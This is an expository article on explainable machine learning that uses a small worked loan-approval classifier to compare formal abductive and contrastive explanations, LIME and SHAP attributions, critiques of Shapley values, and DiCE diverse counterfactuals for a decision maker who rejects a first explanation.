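# Giving another explanation when a decision maker rejects the first one

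## What it means to reject an explanation and ask for another

Explainable AI research develops methods for showing people why a model produced a particular output. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are models that assign a class (such as approve or refuse) to a set of feature values (such as the facts about one loan applicant). An explanation method takes one of a classifier's predictions and returns a reason for it.

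Suppose a loan officer has to sign off on an application. The classifier's output is "approve", and the explanation tool lists the applicant's high income and lack of past defaults as the reason. The officer rejects this explanation. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) treats how to compute another explanation, if one exists, as a crucial problem for the field. Marques-Silva notes that most methods without formal guarantees offer no solution.

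The officer's request is ordinary. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on research in psychology and philosophy to argue that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. People instead pick one or two causes out of many, and explainer and listener may go back and forth until they settle on an explanation both can use. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020) makes the related point that, in inference generally, a reasoner must have more than one candidate explanation in mind to prefer one, and that the preference stays open to revision.

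Rejection here means the officer's refusal to accept the explanation, which is different from refusing the decision. (Machine learning papers often use "reject" for something else, a model that abstains from predicting. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which computes explanations for linear models with a "reject option", uses the word that way.)

The classifier in this case is small enough to check by hand. It has four yes/no features and adds points for each yes: 3 for high income, 2 for no past defaults, 2 for long employment and 1 for savings. It approves when the total is at least 5. The applicant has all four, so the total is 8.

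### Why the officer might refuse a reason

People may disagree about facts, plans, priorities or values. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that these disagreements call for different responses, such as inquiry when a fact is uncertain and perhaps negotiation when interests conflict. If the officer says only "no", the disagreement could be any of these kinds. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list seven ways an explanation can be bad, with examples from credit scoring, and an officer could object on several of these grounds.

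The reason may seem false, and sometimes it is. If the tool had offered "high income and savings", the officer could add 3 and 1 to get 4 and point out that an applicant with only those two things would be refused. Marques-Silva cites such a case, in which an explanation was consistent with both an approved bank loan and a declined one. Such errors are common enough to matter. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) checked the output of LIME, SHAP and Anchor, three popular methods that estimate explanations by sampling the model's behaviour. When the check included background knowledge about the data, SHAP did best, with correctness mostly above 80%, against 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. A reason can also seem false when it is true of the model. An officer who believes that income always decides these cases will object to "no defaults, long employment and savings",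 although 2 + 2 + 1 is 5 and the classifier would approve on those alone.

The reason may rely on a feature the officer is not allowed to use. If the bank's policy forbids staff to weigh length of employment, the officer cannot put "high income and long employment" in the file, even though it is short and true of the model. Martens and colleagues give a worse example. A lender tells a refused applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan would have brought approval, but deliberately withholds that being male instead of female would also have brought it. Acceptable and unacceptable reasons can both be true of the same decision, so replacing an unacceptable reason with an acceptable one does not remove the forbidden feature from the model.

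A simpler reason to reject an explanation is that it is too long. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which the path to one prediction tests five features. An explanation read off the path lists all five, but the values of two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction, so the other three are unnecessary. *Eliminating The Impossible* found that the vast majority of the sampling methods' correct explanations also contained features that could be removed.

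A decision maker may also reject an explanation because they cannot act on it, and what they can act on depends on their job. An officer who must verify documents before signing can use "high income and no defaults" as a checklist, because once the payslips and credit record check out, the approval stands whatever the other two facts are. The same officer cannot use "high income and long employment" if the employer will not answer the phone. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different kind of explanation, because they need to know which changes would alter the result.

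Finally, the decision itself may seem wrong. The officer may know that the applicant lost their job last week, or may think that a threshold of 5 is too lenient. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and an explanation of the classifier answers only the first question.

This last objection is easy to confuse with the others, because people who dislike a reason often dislike the result. In a study described in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), participants rated a model's explanations while helping to train it, and their ratings distinguished the rationales of correct predictions from those of incorrect ones. The same work also discusses "weak acceptance", in which a person agrees with the prediction but finds the explanation problematic. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti,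 Teso and colleagues, 2025) suggests how far the quality of an explanation can differ from that of the prediction. It tested whether a model's confidence in its prediction could pick out the predictions with good explanations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.62 on breast-cancer data but 0.24 on data about whether a person was asleep or awake, where the more confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations. The labels for good and bad explanations were partly simulated from clinical guidelines, so these results only hint at how people would judge them.

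### The definitions, and the loan example worked through

The instance is the applicant's set of feature values. A sufficient set is a set of features that, when held at the instance's values, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation, which answers the question "why approve?", is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Other authors call it a PI-explanation or a sufficient reason.

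A contrastive explanation answers a "why not?" question, such as "why not refuse?" It is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while every other feature stays the same, and no smaller set within it would be enough. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, illustrate "why" and "why not" questions with "Why did I get the loan?" and "Why didn't I get the loan?"

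In symbols, following Marques-Silva, let $\mathcal{F} = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the features and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all possible combinations of their values. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the classes. Let $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ be the instance and $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$ its prediction. A set $\mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathcal{F}$ is sufficient if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

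and it is an abductive explanation if, in addition, $\mathcal{X} \setminus \{t\}$ is not sufficient for any $t \in \mathcal{X}$. Testing the removal of one feature at a time is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never spoils it. If no single removal leaves a sufficient set, no larger removal can.

A set $\mathcal{Y} \subseteq \mathcal{F}$ can change the prediction if

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin \mathcal{Y}} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$$

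and it is a contrastive explanation if no $\mathcal{Y} \setminus \{t\}$ can. The first formula is about every possible input and the second needs only one, which is why a single example can prove that a change works while no handful of examples can prove sufficiency.

In the loan example, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The classifier approves when $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 \geq 5$, and the applicant is $(1,1,1,1)$. All the weights are positive, so the score is lowest when every free feature is 0. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when its weights add up to 5 or more. Changing a set of features to "no" subtracts their weights from the applicant's score of 8, and the decision flips when the new score is below 5.

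| Set | Kind | The addition | If one feature leaves the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, no defaults | abductive | 3 + 2 = 5, approve | 2 or 3: no longer sufficient |
| income, employment | abductive | 3 + 2 = 5, approve | 2 or 3: no longer sufficient |
| no defaults, employment, savings | abductive | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, approve | 3, 3 or 4: no longer sufficient |
| income, no defaults | contrastive | 8 − 5 = 3, refuse | 6 or 5 remains: still approve |
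| income, employment | contrastive | 8 − 5 = 3, refuse | 6 or 5 remains: still approve |
| income, savings | contrastive | 8 − 4 = 4, refuse | 7 or 5 remains: still approve |
| no defaults, employment | contrastive | 8 − 4 = 4, refuse | 6 remains either way: still approve |

There are no other abductive or contrastive explanations. Four features have sixteen subsets, and seven of these have a weight of at least 5. Three of the seven are the abductive explanations above, and each of the other four contains one of them plus at least one unnecessary feature. Nine subsets have a weight of at least 4, enough to bring the total below 5. Four of the nine are the contrastive explanations, and each of the other five contains one of them.

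Two sets appear in the table twice. "Income and no defaults" is an abductive explanation, because those two facts guarantee approval, and also a contrastive one, because losing both brings refusal. These are different claims, and if a tool prints only the feature names, the officer has to guess which one is meant. No single feature is decisive here. If the applicant lost only the high income, for example, the total would be exactly 5, which is still enough for approval.

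The example also helps show why explanations can disagree. If one tool returns "income and no defaults" and another returns "income and employment", both can be correct. Marques-Silva argues that, formally, differing explanations are different abductive explanations of the same prediction. Someone still has to check that each one is sufficient, because two tools can also differ when one of them is wrong.

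### Five tests for a sequence of answers

Whether the officer finally agrees is a poor measure of a second or third explanation, because a method that kept explaining until the officer agreed would score well even if the officer never weighed the explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people who were deciding on shift plans with AI advice. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, and neither their acceptance rate nor their confidence changed significantly. The explanation seems to have reassured them without their weighing it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise reports that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought.

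It is better to judge the sequence of explanations. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) describes the setting where this matters. There are typically too many explanations to compute all at once, so it makes sense to derive them one by one. After each, the user either stops, satisfied, or asks for another. The sequence should pass five tests to be worth the officer's time.

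1. Every answer is correct. Each set offered as sufficient really is sufficient, over all the inputs the method claims to cover. An explanation with such a proof is a formal explanation; one without it is heuristic, and may still happen to be right.
2. No answer repeats an earlier one. Rewording "income and no defaults" does not make it a second reason, and neither does adding "and savings" to it.
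3. The method can say when none is left. After the three abductive explanations of the loan, the right reply to a fourth request is that no fourth exists. An officer who has turned down all three then knows that the quarrel is with the classifier.
4. The order has a rationale. Smallest first is a natural choice, but *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) shows a puzzle step where the smaller explanation, with four facts and three constraints, is harder to follow than one with eight facts and a single constraint.
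5. The wait for each answer is bounded. The officer should not get two explanations in a second and then sit for an hour, with no idea whether a third is coming.

The second, third and fifth tests have exact counterparts in the theory that de Colnet and Marquis use. A procedure receives the answers already found and must return a new one, or "false" if there is none, within a time limit that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the number of answers so far. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of model, and for many kinds the results from computational complexity are discouraging.

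That theory does not address the fourth test, which is also the one most open to abuse. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can choose an explanation that steers people away from contesting a decision, for instance by citing an acceptable feature, such as post code, that stands in for a legally protected one. Giving the explanation the officer is most likely to accept is a rationale of a sort, but a defensible order has to serve the officer's question.

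### Three responses to a rejection

One response is to offer more evidence of the same kind, such as more features from the list, another run of the tool, or a chance to try other inputs. Hardly anyone defends this as a theory of what to do after a rejection, and it is more of a habit that popular tools encourage. There are partial arguments for it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* proposes to study interfaces in which users select the features they want explained. Mittelstadt and colleagues grant that experts can use simplified models of a classifier as a "do it yourself kit" for asking their own what-if questions, but doubt the kit's value for people who do not know where the simplification breaks down. However, more output may not contain another reason. Martens and colleagues describe a case in which SHAP, run twice on the same data with different random seeds, returned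 two different sets of important features. A loan officer given both sets would learn that the tool is unstable but nothing new about the loan.

Researchers in formal explainability hold that the method should enumerate proven alternatives. Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and colleagues, and de Colnet and Marquis work on ways to do this, using logic to derive explanations from the model itself. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) proved that the wait between explanations stays manageable for linear classifiers, like the one in the loan example. Enumeration suits an officer who finds a true reason too long or impossible to verify. It helps much less if the officer thinks the approval is a mistake, because each explanation is another proof that the classifier would approve.

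For that officer, it may be better to reconsider the model, or at least its role in the decision. Researchers who support doing so propose different changes. Stradiotti and colleagues argue that a model should withhold a prediction it cannot explain satisfactorily and pass the case to a person. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) presents CAIPI, a method in which users change the classifier by correcting it when it is right, or wrong, for the wrong reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations that let people contest whether a decision is justified. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that the system help the decision maker weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis, here that the applicant will repay and that the applicant will not, instead of issuing a recommendation and then explaining it.

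## Feature attribution: one list of scores as the whole answer

A loan officer who asks software for an explanation may well get a feature attribution, such as those from LIME and SHAP, which scores each feature's influence on the prediction. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) note in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* that neither tool can enumerate explanations, so neither has another to offer if the officer rejects the first.

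Defenders of attribution can reply that the officer does not need a second explanation. An abductive explanation such as "income and no defaults" leaves out employment and savings, so the officer can reasonably ask for another. On this view, a second explanation would add nothing to an attribution, because it already scores all four features and an officer who dislikes the first feature can read on to the next.

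Attribution also has practical advantages. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they run on any classifier, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret. They are also fast. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used both tools to explain predictions about loan applicants with twenty features, and each needed only 3,000 samples per explanation. A proof of sufficiency has to cover every possible input, and twenty yes/no features allow more than a million inputs. Versions of SHAP for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, take even less computation than LIME, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

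### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the classifier with a simpler model near the instance. It makes up variations on the instance, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the variations that are closest to the instance. Then it fits a linear model to the results. In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients $w_0, \dots, w_m$ that minimise

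$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi(\mathbf{z}) \Big(\kappa(\mathbf{z}) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a variation, $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ is its weight, and $\kappa(\mathbf{z})$ counts as 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The scores are $w_1, \dots, w_m$. The rule that turns closeness into weight is the kernel.

The loan classifier has only sixteen possible inputs, so the fit needs no sampling. If all sixteen get the same weight, each coefficient is the approval rate among applicants with a "yes" for that feature minus the rate among applicants with a "no". For income this is 6/8 − 1/8 = 5/8. The other coefficients are 3/8 for no defaults, 3/8 for employment and 1/8 for savings.

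SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. The method needs a value function $v$, which assigns a worth to every set of features. $v(\mathcal{S})$ is usually the model's average output when the features in $\mathcal{S}$ have the instance's values and the rest vary.

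Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in random order. Each new fact moves the average output up or down. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the moves it causes, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{S}|!\,(m - |\mathcal{S}| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(\mathcal{S} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathcal{S})\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $\mathcal{S}$ come before feature $i$.

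*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three axioms that Shapley values satisfy. Under symmetry, two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never adds anything gets zero. Under additivity, if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The scores must also add up to the total payoff, which for SHAP is the prediction minus the average output when no features are known.

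Only one list of scores meets all these conditions. Any value function minus $v(\emptyset)$ is a sum of simple functions, each of which equals some amount $c$, possibly negative, when all the features in a set $\mathcal{T}$ are present, and zero otherwise. Features outside $\mathcal{T}$ never add anything, so they get zero. Features inside $\mathcal{T}$ are interchangeable, so each gets $c/|\mathcal{T}|$. Additivity then requires each feature's score to be the sum of its shares from these simple functions.

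SHAP's main theoretical attraction is that its exact scores are unique for a given $v$. This is an obstacle for an officer who wants another explanation, because the only way to get a different list of exact scores is to change $v$.

### What happens when the officer rejects income

Suppose each unknown feature in the loan example is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", independently of the others. Then $v(\mathcal{S})$ is the share of applicants the classifier approves among those who match this applicant on $\mathcal{S}$. When no features are known, it is 7/16, because seven of the sixteen possible applicants reach 5 points. The following table shows how to calculate the score for income.

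| Already known | Approval rate | Rate once income is known | Gain | Weight | Gain × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7/16 | 3/4 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 15/192 |
| no defaults | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/12 | 6/192 |
| employment | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/12 | 6/192 |
| savings | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/192 |
| no defaults, employment | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/192 |
| no defaults, savings | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/192 |
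| employment, savings | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/192 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Income therefore scores 43/192, or about 0.22. The same steps give 27/192 each for no defaults and employment, and 11/192 for savings. The four scores add up to 108/192 = 9/16, which is the difference between 7/16 and certain approval.

Now the officer says that income is not an acceptable reason. Running the computation again gives the same scores, 43/192, 27/192, 27/192 and 11/192, because the officer's objection is not part of the formula.

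The officer could cross out income and take the next two features on the list, no defaults and employment. Each has a weight of 2 in the classifier, for a total of 4, so an applicant with only those two facts would be refused. The explanation that avoids income also needs savings, which has the lowest score and is therefore the first feature a busy reader would ignore.

The information the officer wants was available during the calculation. In this example $v(\mathcal{S}) = 1$ exactly when $\mathcal{S}$ is sufficient, because an approval rate of 1 means that every way of filling in the other features leads to approval. Several entries in the table equal 1, including the one for no defaults, employment and savings together. But SHAP averages sixteen values of $v$ into four scores, and in general the values can't be recovered from the scores.

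Two other classifiers show this. Classifier A approves anyone who has both high income and no defaults, or both long employment and savings. Classifier B approves anyone who has both high income and long employment, or both no defaults and savings. For an applicant with all four features, every feature scores 9/64 under both classifiers, because each classifier treats the four features symmetrically. But high income and no defaults together guarantee approval under A but not under B. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell which pairs are sufficient for approval.

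The scores are more useful for the original loan classifier, where every sufficient set has scores that add up to at least 65/192 and every other set reaches at most 54/192. An officer who knew a threshold between these totals could find the sufficient sets by adding scores. But finding the threshold requires checking which sets are sufficient, and the scores of A and B have no such threshold.

### Six lists for one approval

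Someone who wants another answer from an attribution tool will run it again, change a setting or switch to a different tool. This often produces a different list. The table below shows six such lists for the same applicant and classifier. None of them involves sampling, so the differences are not due to chance.

| Method and setting | Income | No defaults | Employment | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
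| SHAP, unknown features equally likely to be "yes" or "no" | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SHAP, against an applicant with four "no"s | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| SHAP, against an applicant who has only no defaults and long employment | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SHAP, without income as a player | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| LIME, equal weight for all sixteen applicants | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
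| LIME, only applicants who differ in at most one fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the background data, the cases SHAP uses to fill in unknown features, changes the comparison. The scores in the third row explain why this applicant got a loan when a particular refused applicant did not. Both have no defaults and long employment, so those features get zero. Either high income or savings would have lifted the refused applicant from 4 points to at least 5, so these two features share the credit equally. This is a good explanation of the difference between the two applicants, but its top two features, income and savings, do not guarantee approval.

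Real features also depend on one another, so a tool must choose how to fill in the ones it treats as unknown. To estimate the average output when only income is known, it can take the other features from people with similar incomes (a conditional value function) or from people regardless of income (an interventional one). Kumar and colleagues argue that both have serious problems. With a conditional function, a feature that the model does not use can get credit because it helps to predict one that the model does use. An interventional function tests the model on combinations of features that may never occur in real life, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which a model discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so its SHAP explanations looked fair.

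In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. An officer's two lists may therefore differ because they rest on different assumptions about missing information.

The fourth row comes closest to respecting the officer's objection. Income stays unknown, and SHAP divides the credit among the other three features. Their scores add up to 9/16, which takes the approval rate from 7/16 to 1, so the officer learns from the total that these three facts together guarantee approval. The individual scores do not show whether a smaller set would be sufficient, and the tool has no rule for what to leave out if the officer objects again.

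Leaving features in or out can also change the list of scores for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one feature is an exact copy of another. Removing the copy from the explanation changes the scores of both remaining features, even though the model gives the same output on every real case. They point out that if one of the identical features were sensitive and the other innocuous, two fairness audits of the same model could report different results.

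LIME's kernel matters just as much. In the last row, only the applicant and the four people who differ from the applicant in one fact have any weight. The classifier approves all five, so the best linear fit is flat and every score is zero. This correctly describes what happens very close to the applicant, whereas the fifth row describes the average effect of each feature over all possible applicants.

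Changing the random seed, unlike changing these settings, only estimates the same scores again. The results can still differ, as they did in the case Martens and colleagues describe, because LIME and many versions of SHAP draw random samples. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME. With enough samples, the lists from different runs would converge, and the officer would get the explanation they had already rejected.

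Patel's main experiment tested a subtler change, storing age in bands rather than as a continuous quantity. The classifier stayed the same. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than its normal run-to-run variation in all six conditions, while LIME's raw score did so in only two. In between 45% and 94% of instances, SHAP's age score changed substantially but the predicted class did not. However, the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. This is some reassurance for people who read only the ranking, but it also means that an officer hoping for a different reason would get different scores for the same top features.

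### How often the methods disagree, and what people do then

To study how people compare several attribution tools on real data, Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of a prediction are different quantities. They cared whether the top features were the same, in the same order and with the same signs. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

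The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how quickly a model's output changes as each input changes. The test data were news articles, images, and tables about criminal defendants and loan applicants.

For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. KernelSHAP's results were exact because the researchers could cover all 128 subsets of the seven features. They ran the other sampling methods until further samples made little difference. Most of this disagreement must therefore come from what the methods measure, and more computing time would not remove it.

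The methods agreed less on the loan data, which had twenty features, and even less on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top eleven words in the same position. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same regions of an image, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two, and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs 7.0% of the time. In about a third of their reasons, they cited the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it came out. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. In many of the rest, they said LIME and SHAP were the usual tools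 for tabular data.

Fourteen of these participants had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% for practitioners who either used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do represents twelve of these fourteen people. It is better evidence that practitioners lacked a standard procedure than of how common each habit is.

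Choosing a tool by intuition is especially risky after a decision maker has rejected the first explanation. An officer who believes that employment decides these cases can try tools until one ranks employment first. The resulting list agrees with the officer's belief but doesn't test it. The tools' lists are measurements of different things under the same heading, not competing reasons for the officer to weigh.

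Researchers have since made more progress in explaining the disagreement than in removing it. Sarpong and Commey trace it to five choices: how to represent a missing feature, what to compare the instance with, what path to follow between the two, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the layers of a network. They argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes little sense, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist for authors to report their assumptions. This would help the officer see why two lists differ, but he or she would still have to decide which question to ask.

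*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more closely, which lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. This may be useful to someone who wants a stable list, but it does not help a person who has rejected the list. A second tool would return much the same unwelcome answer, and both tools would be explaining a different model from the original.

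### Can the scores be wrong about what matters?

Beyond the complaint that the scores are incomplete, some researchers who work on abductive explanations argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can have a score of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero score.

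*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model that has two yes/no features and outputs a number instead of a class. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. If the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. In the instance being explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1. The first feature guarantees that output by itself, so the second is irrelevant.

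With nothing known, the average output is 3/4. Learning the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. But if the second feature is already known, the average is 5/4, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. These cancel, so the first feature scores zero even though it fixes the output. Learning the second feature raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes later, so the second feature scores 1/4.

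The same thing can happen with yes/no classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 classifiers that use four yes/no features and do not give everyone the same answer. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the sixteen possible instances. Across all 1,048,544 instances, there were 105,184 such cases, or about one for every ten instances. The worst case, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, occurred in 1.90% of the classifiers. The survey gave every possible classifier equal weight, including many that no bank would train, so its percentages don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

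It does not occur in the loan example. All four features are relevant, and learning that the applicant has one more "yes" never lowers the approval rate, so no losses cancel the gains.

How serious the problem is depends on what people take the scores to mean. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, assumes that a feature should have no importance if no abductive explanation contains it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) uses extreme cases to answer the objection that Shapley values and relevance are different measures and need not match. In a single classifier, a feature of the greatest importance for the prediction can score zero while one that plays no part in guaranteeing or changing the prediction gets the largest score.

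These cases do not fully refute the objection, which accepts that the measures can disagree. In the two-feature example, the score of 1/4 is accurate as a statement about averages, since someone who knew nothing else would change their estimate on learning the second feature. The critics have a stronger case about how people use the scores. An officer who takes the grounds for a decision from the top of that list will cite a fact that does not guarantee the decision and leave out the one that does.

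The critics have also tried to repair SHAP by keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the value function, whose use of averages they blame for the faults. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed new value functions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) used one modelled on the study of voting, where a group of voters either can or cannot pass a motion. The natural version for explanations gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0, as the critics think they should.

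This repair has a price. Estimating an average takes a modest number of samples, whereas finding the new value of a set exactly takes a sufficiency test, so the scores lose some of the speed that made attribution attractive. (A later approach computes scores by counting abductive explanations, which requires finding them first.)

For the loan, the new value function gives income 5/12, no defaults 3/12, employment 3/12 and savings 1/12. These are the same scores as in the comparison with an applicant who has four "no"s, because with positive weights a set is sufficient exactly when it secures approval for someone with nothing else. If the officer rejects income, the next two features on the list are still no defaults and employment, which together do not secure the loan. Every feature of classifiers A and B now scores 1/4, so the scores still do not show which pairs guarantee approval.

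## Searching for several explanations without proof

Attribution tools give a loan officer one list of scores, but several other methods that also offer no proof return more than one explanation of the same prediction. These methods are practical because an officer with an open file needs two or three good reasons soon, and the reasons should differ enough to be worth comparing. Proving that a reason holds for every possible applicant takes computing time, and most of the cases the proof covers will never occur in a real application.

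Some of these methods look for counterfactuals, which in the loan example are similar applicants whom the classifier would refuse. Others look for parts of the input that seem to be enough on their own to keep the prediction.

### Diverse counterfactuals

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced DiCE, which generates a set of counterfactuals together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan were thinking of applicants who had been refused. An applicant who learns that a different house rent would have brought approval may be unable to move, so a second counterfactual that changes something else could be more useful. A second counterfactual could similarly help an officer who finds the first comparison unconvincing.

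To find $k$ counterfactuals $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_k$ for an instance $\mathbf{v}$, DiCE minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(\mathbf{c}_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{v}) - \lambda_2 \det(\mathbf{K})$$

where $f$ is the model's numerical output and $y$ is the other class. The first term penalises candidates that do not reach the other class. It falls to zero once a candidate is safely across, so DiCE gains nothing by pushing further and demanding bigger changes. The second term is the average distance from the instance. For yes/no features, this is the share of features that differ. For numbers, it is the size of the change divided by a measure of how much the feature usually varies (the median absolute deviation).

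The third term rewards diversity. $\mathbf{K}$ is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries $K_{ij} = 1/(1 + \text{dist}(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{c}_j))$. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant of $\mathbf{K}$ is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 for duplicates and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1. The following table applies these weights to the loan example, assuming that the first term is zero for every refused applicant. Each counterfactual in the table changes two of the four facts, so its closeness term is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25.

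| Two refused applicants | Distance apart | Determinant | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same one twice, without high income or savings | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| one without high income or savings; one with past defaults and without high income | 1/2 | 5/9 | −0.31 |
| one without high income or savings; one with past defaults and without long employment | 1 | 3/4 | −0.50 |

No pair of refused applicants has a lower loss than the last pair. The two applicants in that pair have no changed facts in common, so an officer who doesn't care about income can still learn something from the second applicant.

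For real models, DiCE starts from random points and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss for up to 5,000 steps. The loss can have many local minima, so DiCE may not find the best set of explanations, and some explanations in the set may not reach the other class. The user can fix certain features or limit the range of others.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 instances, using neural networks trained on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail. They requested up to ten counterfactuals at a time, and nearly 100% of the results were unique and changed the predicted class. On the bail data, the next best method restarted an ordinary counterfactual search from random points and produced mostly duplicates or failures when asked for ten. On one loan dataset, the numerical features of DiCE's counterfactuals differed from one another up to eleven times as much as those of the alternative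 methods. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original instance.

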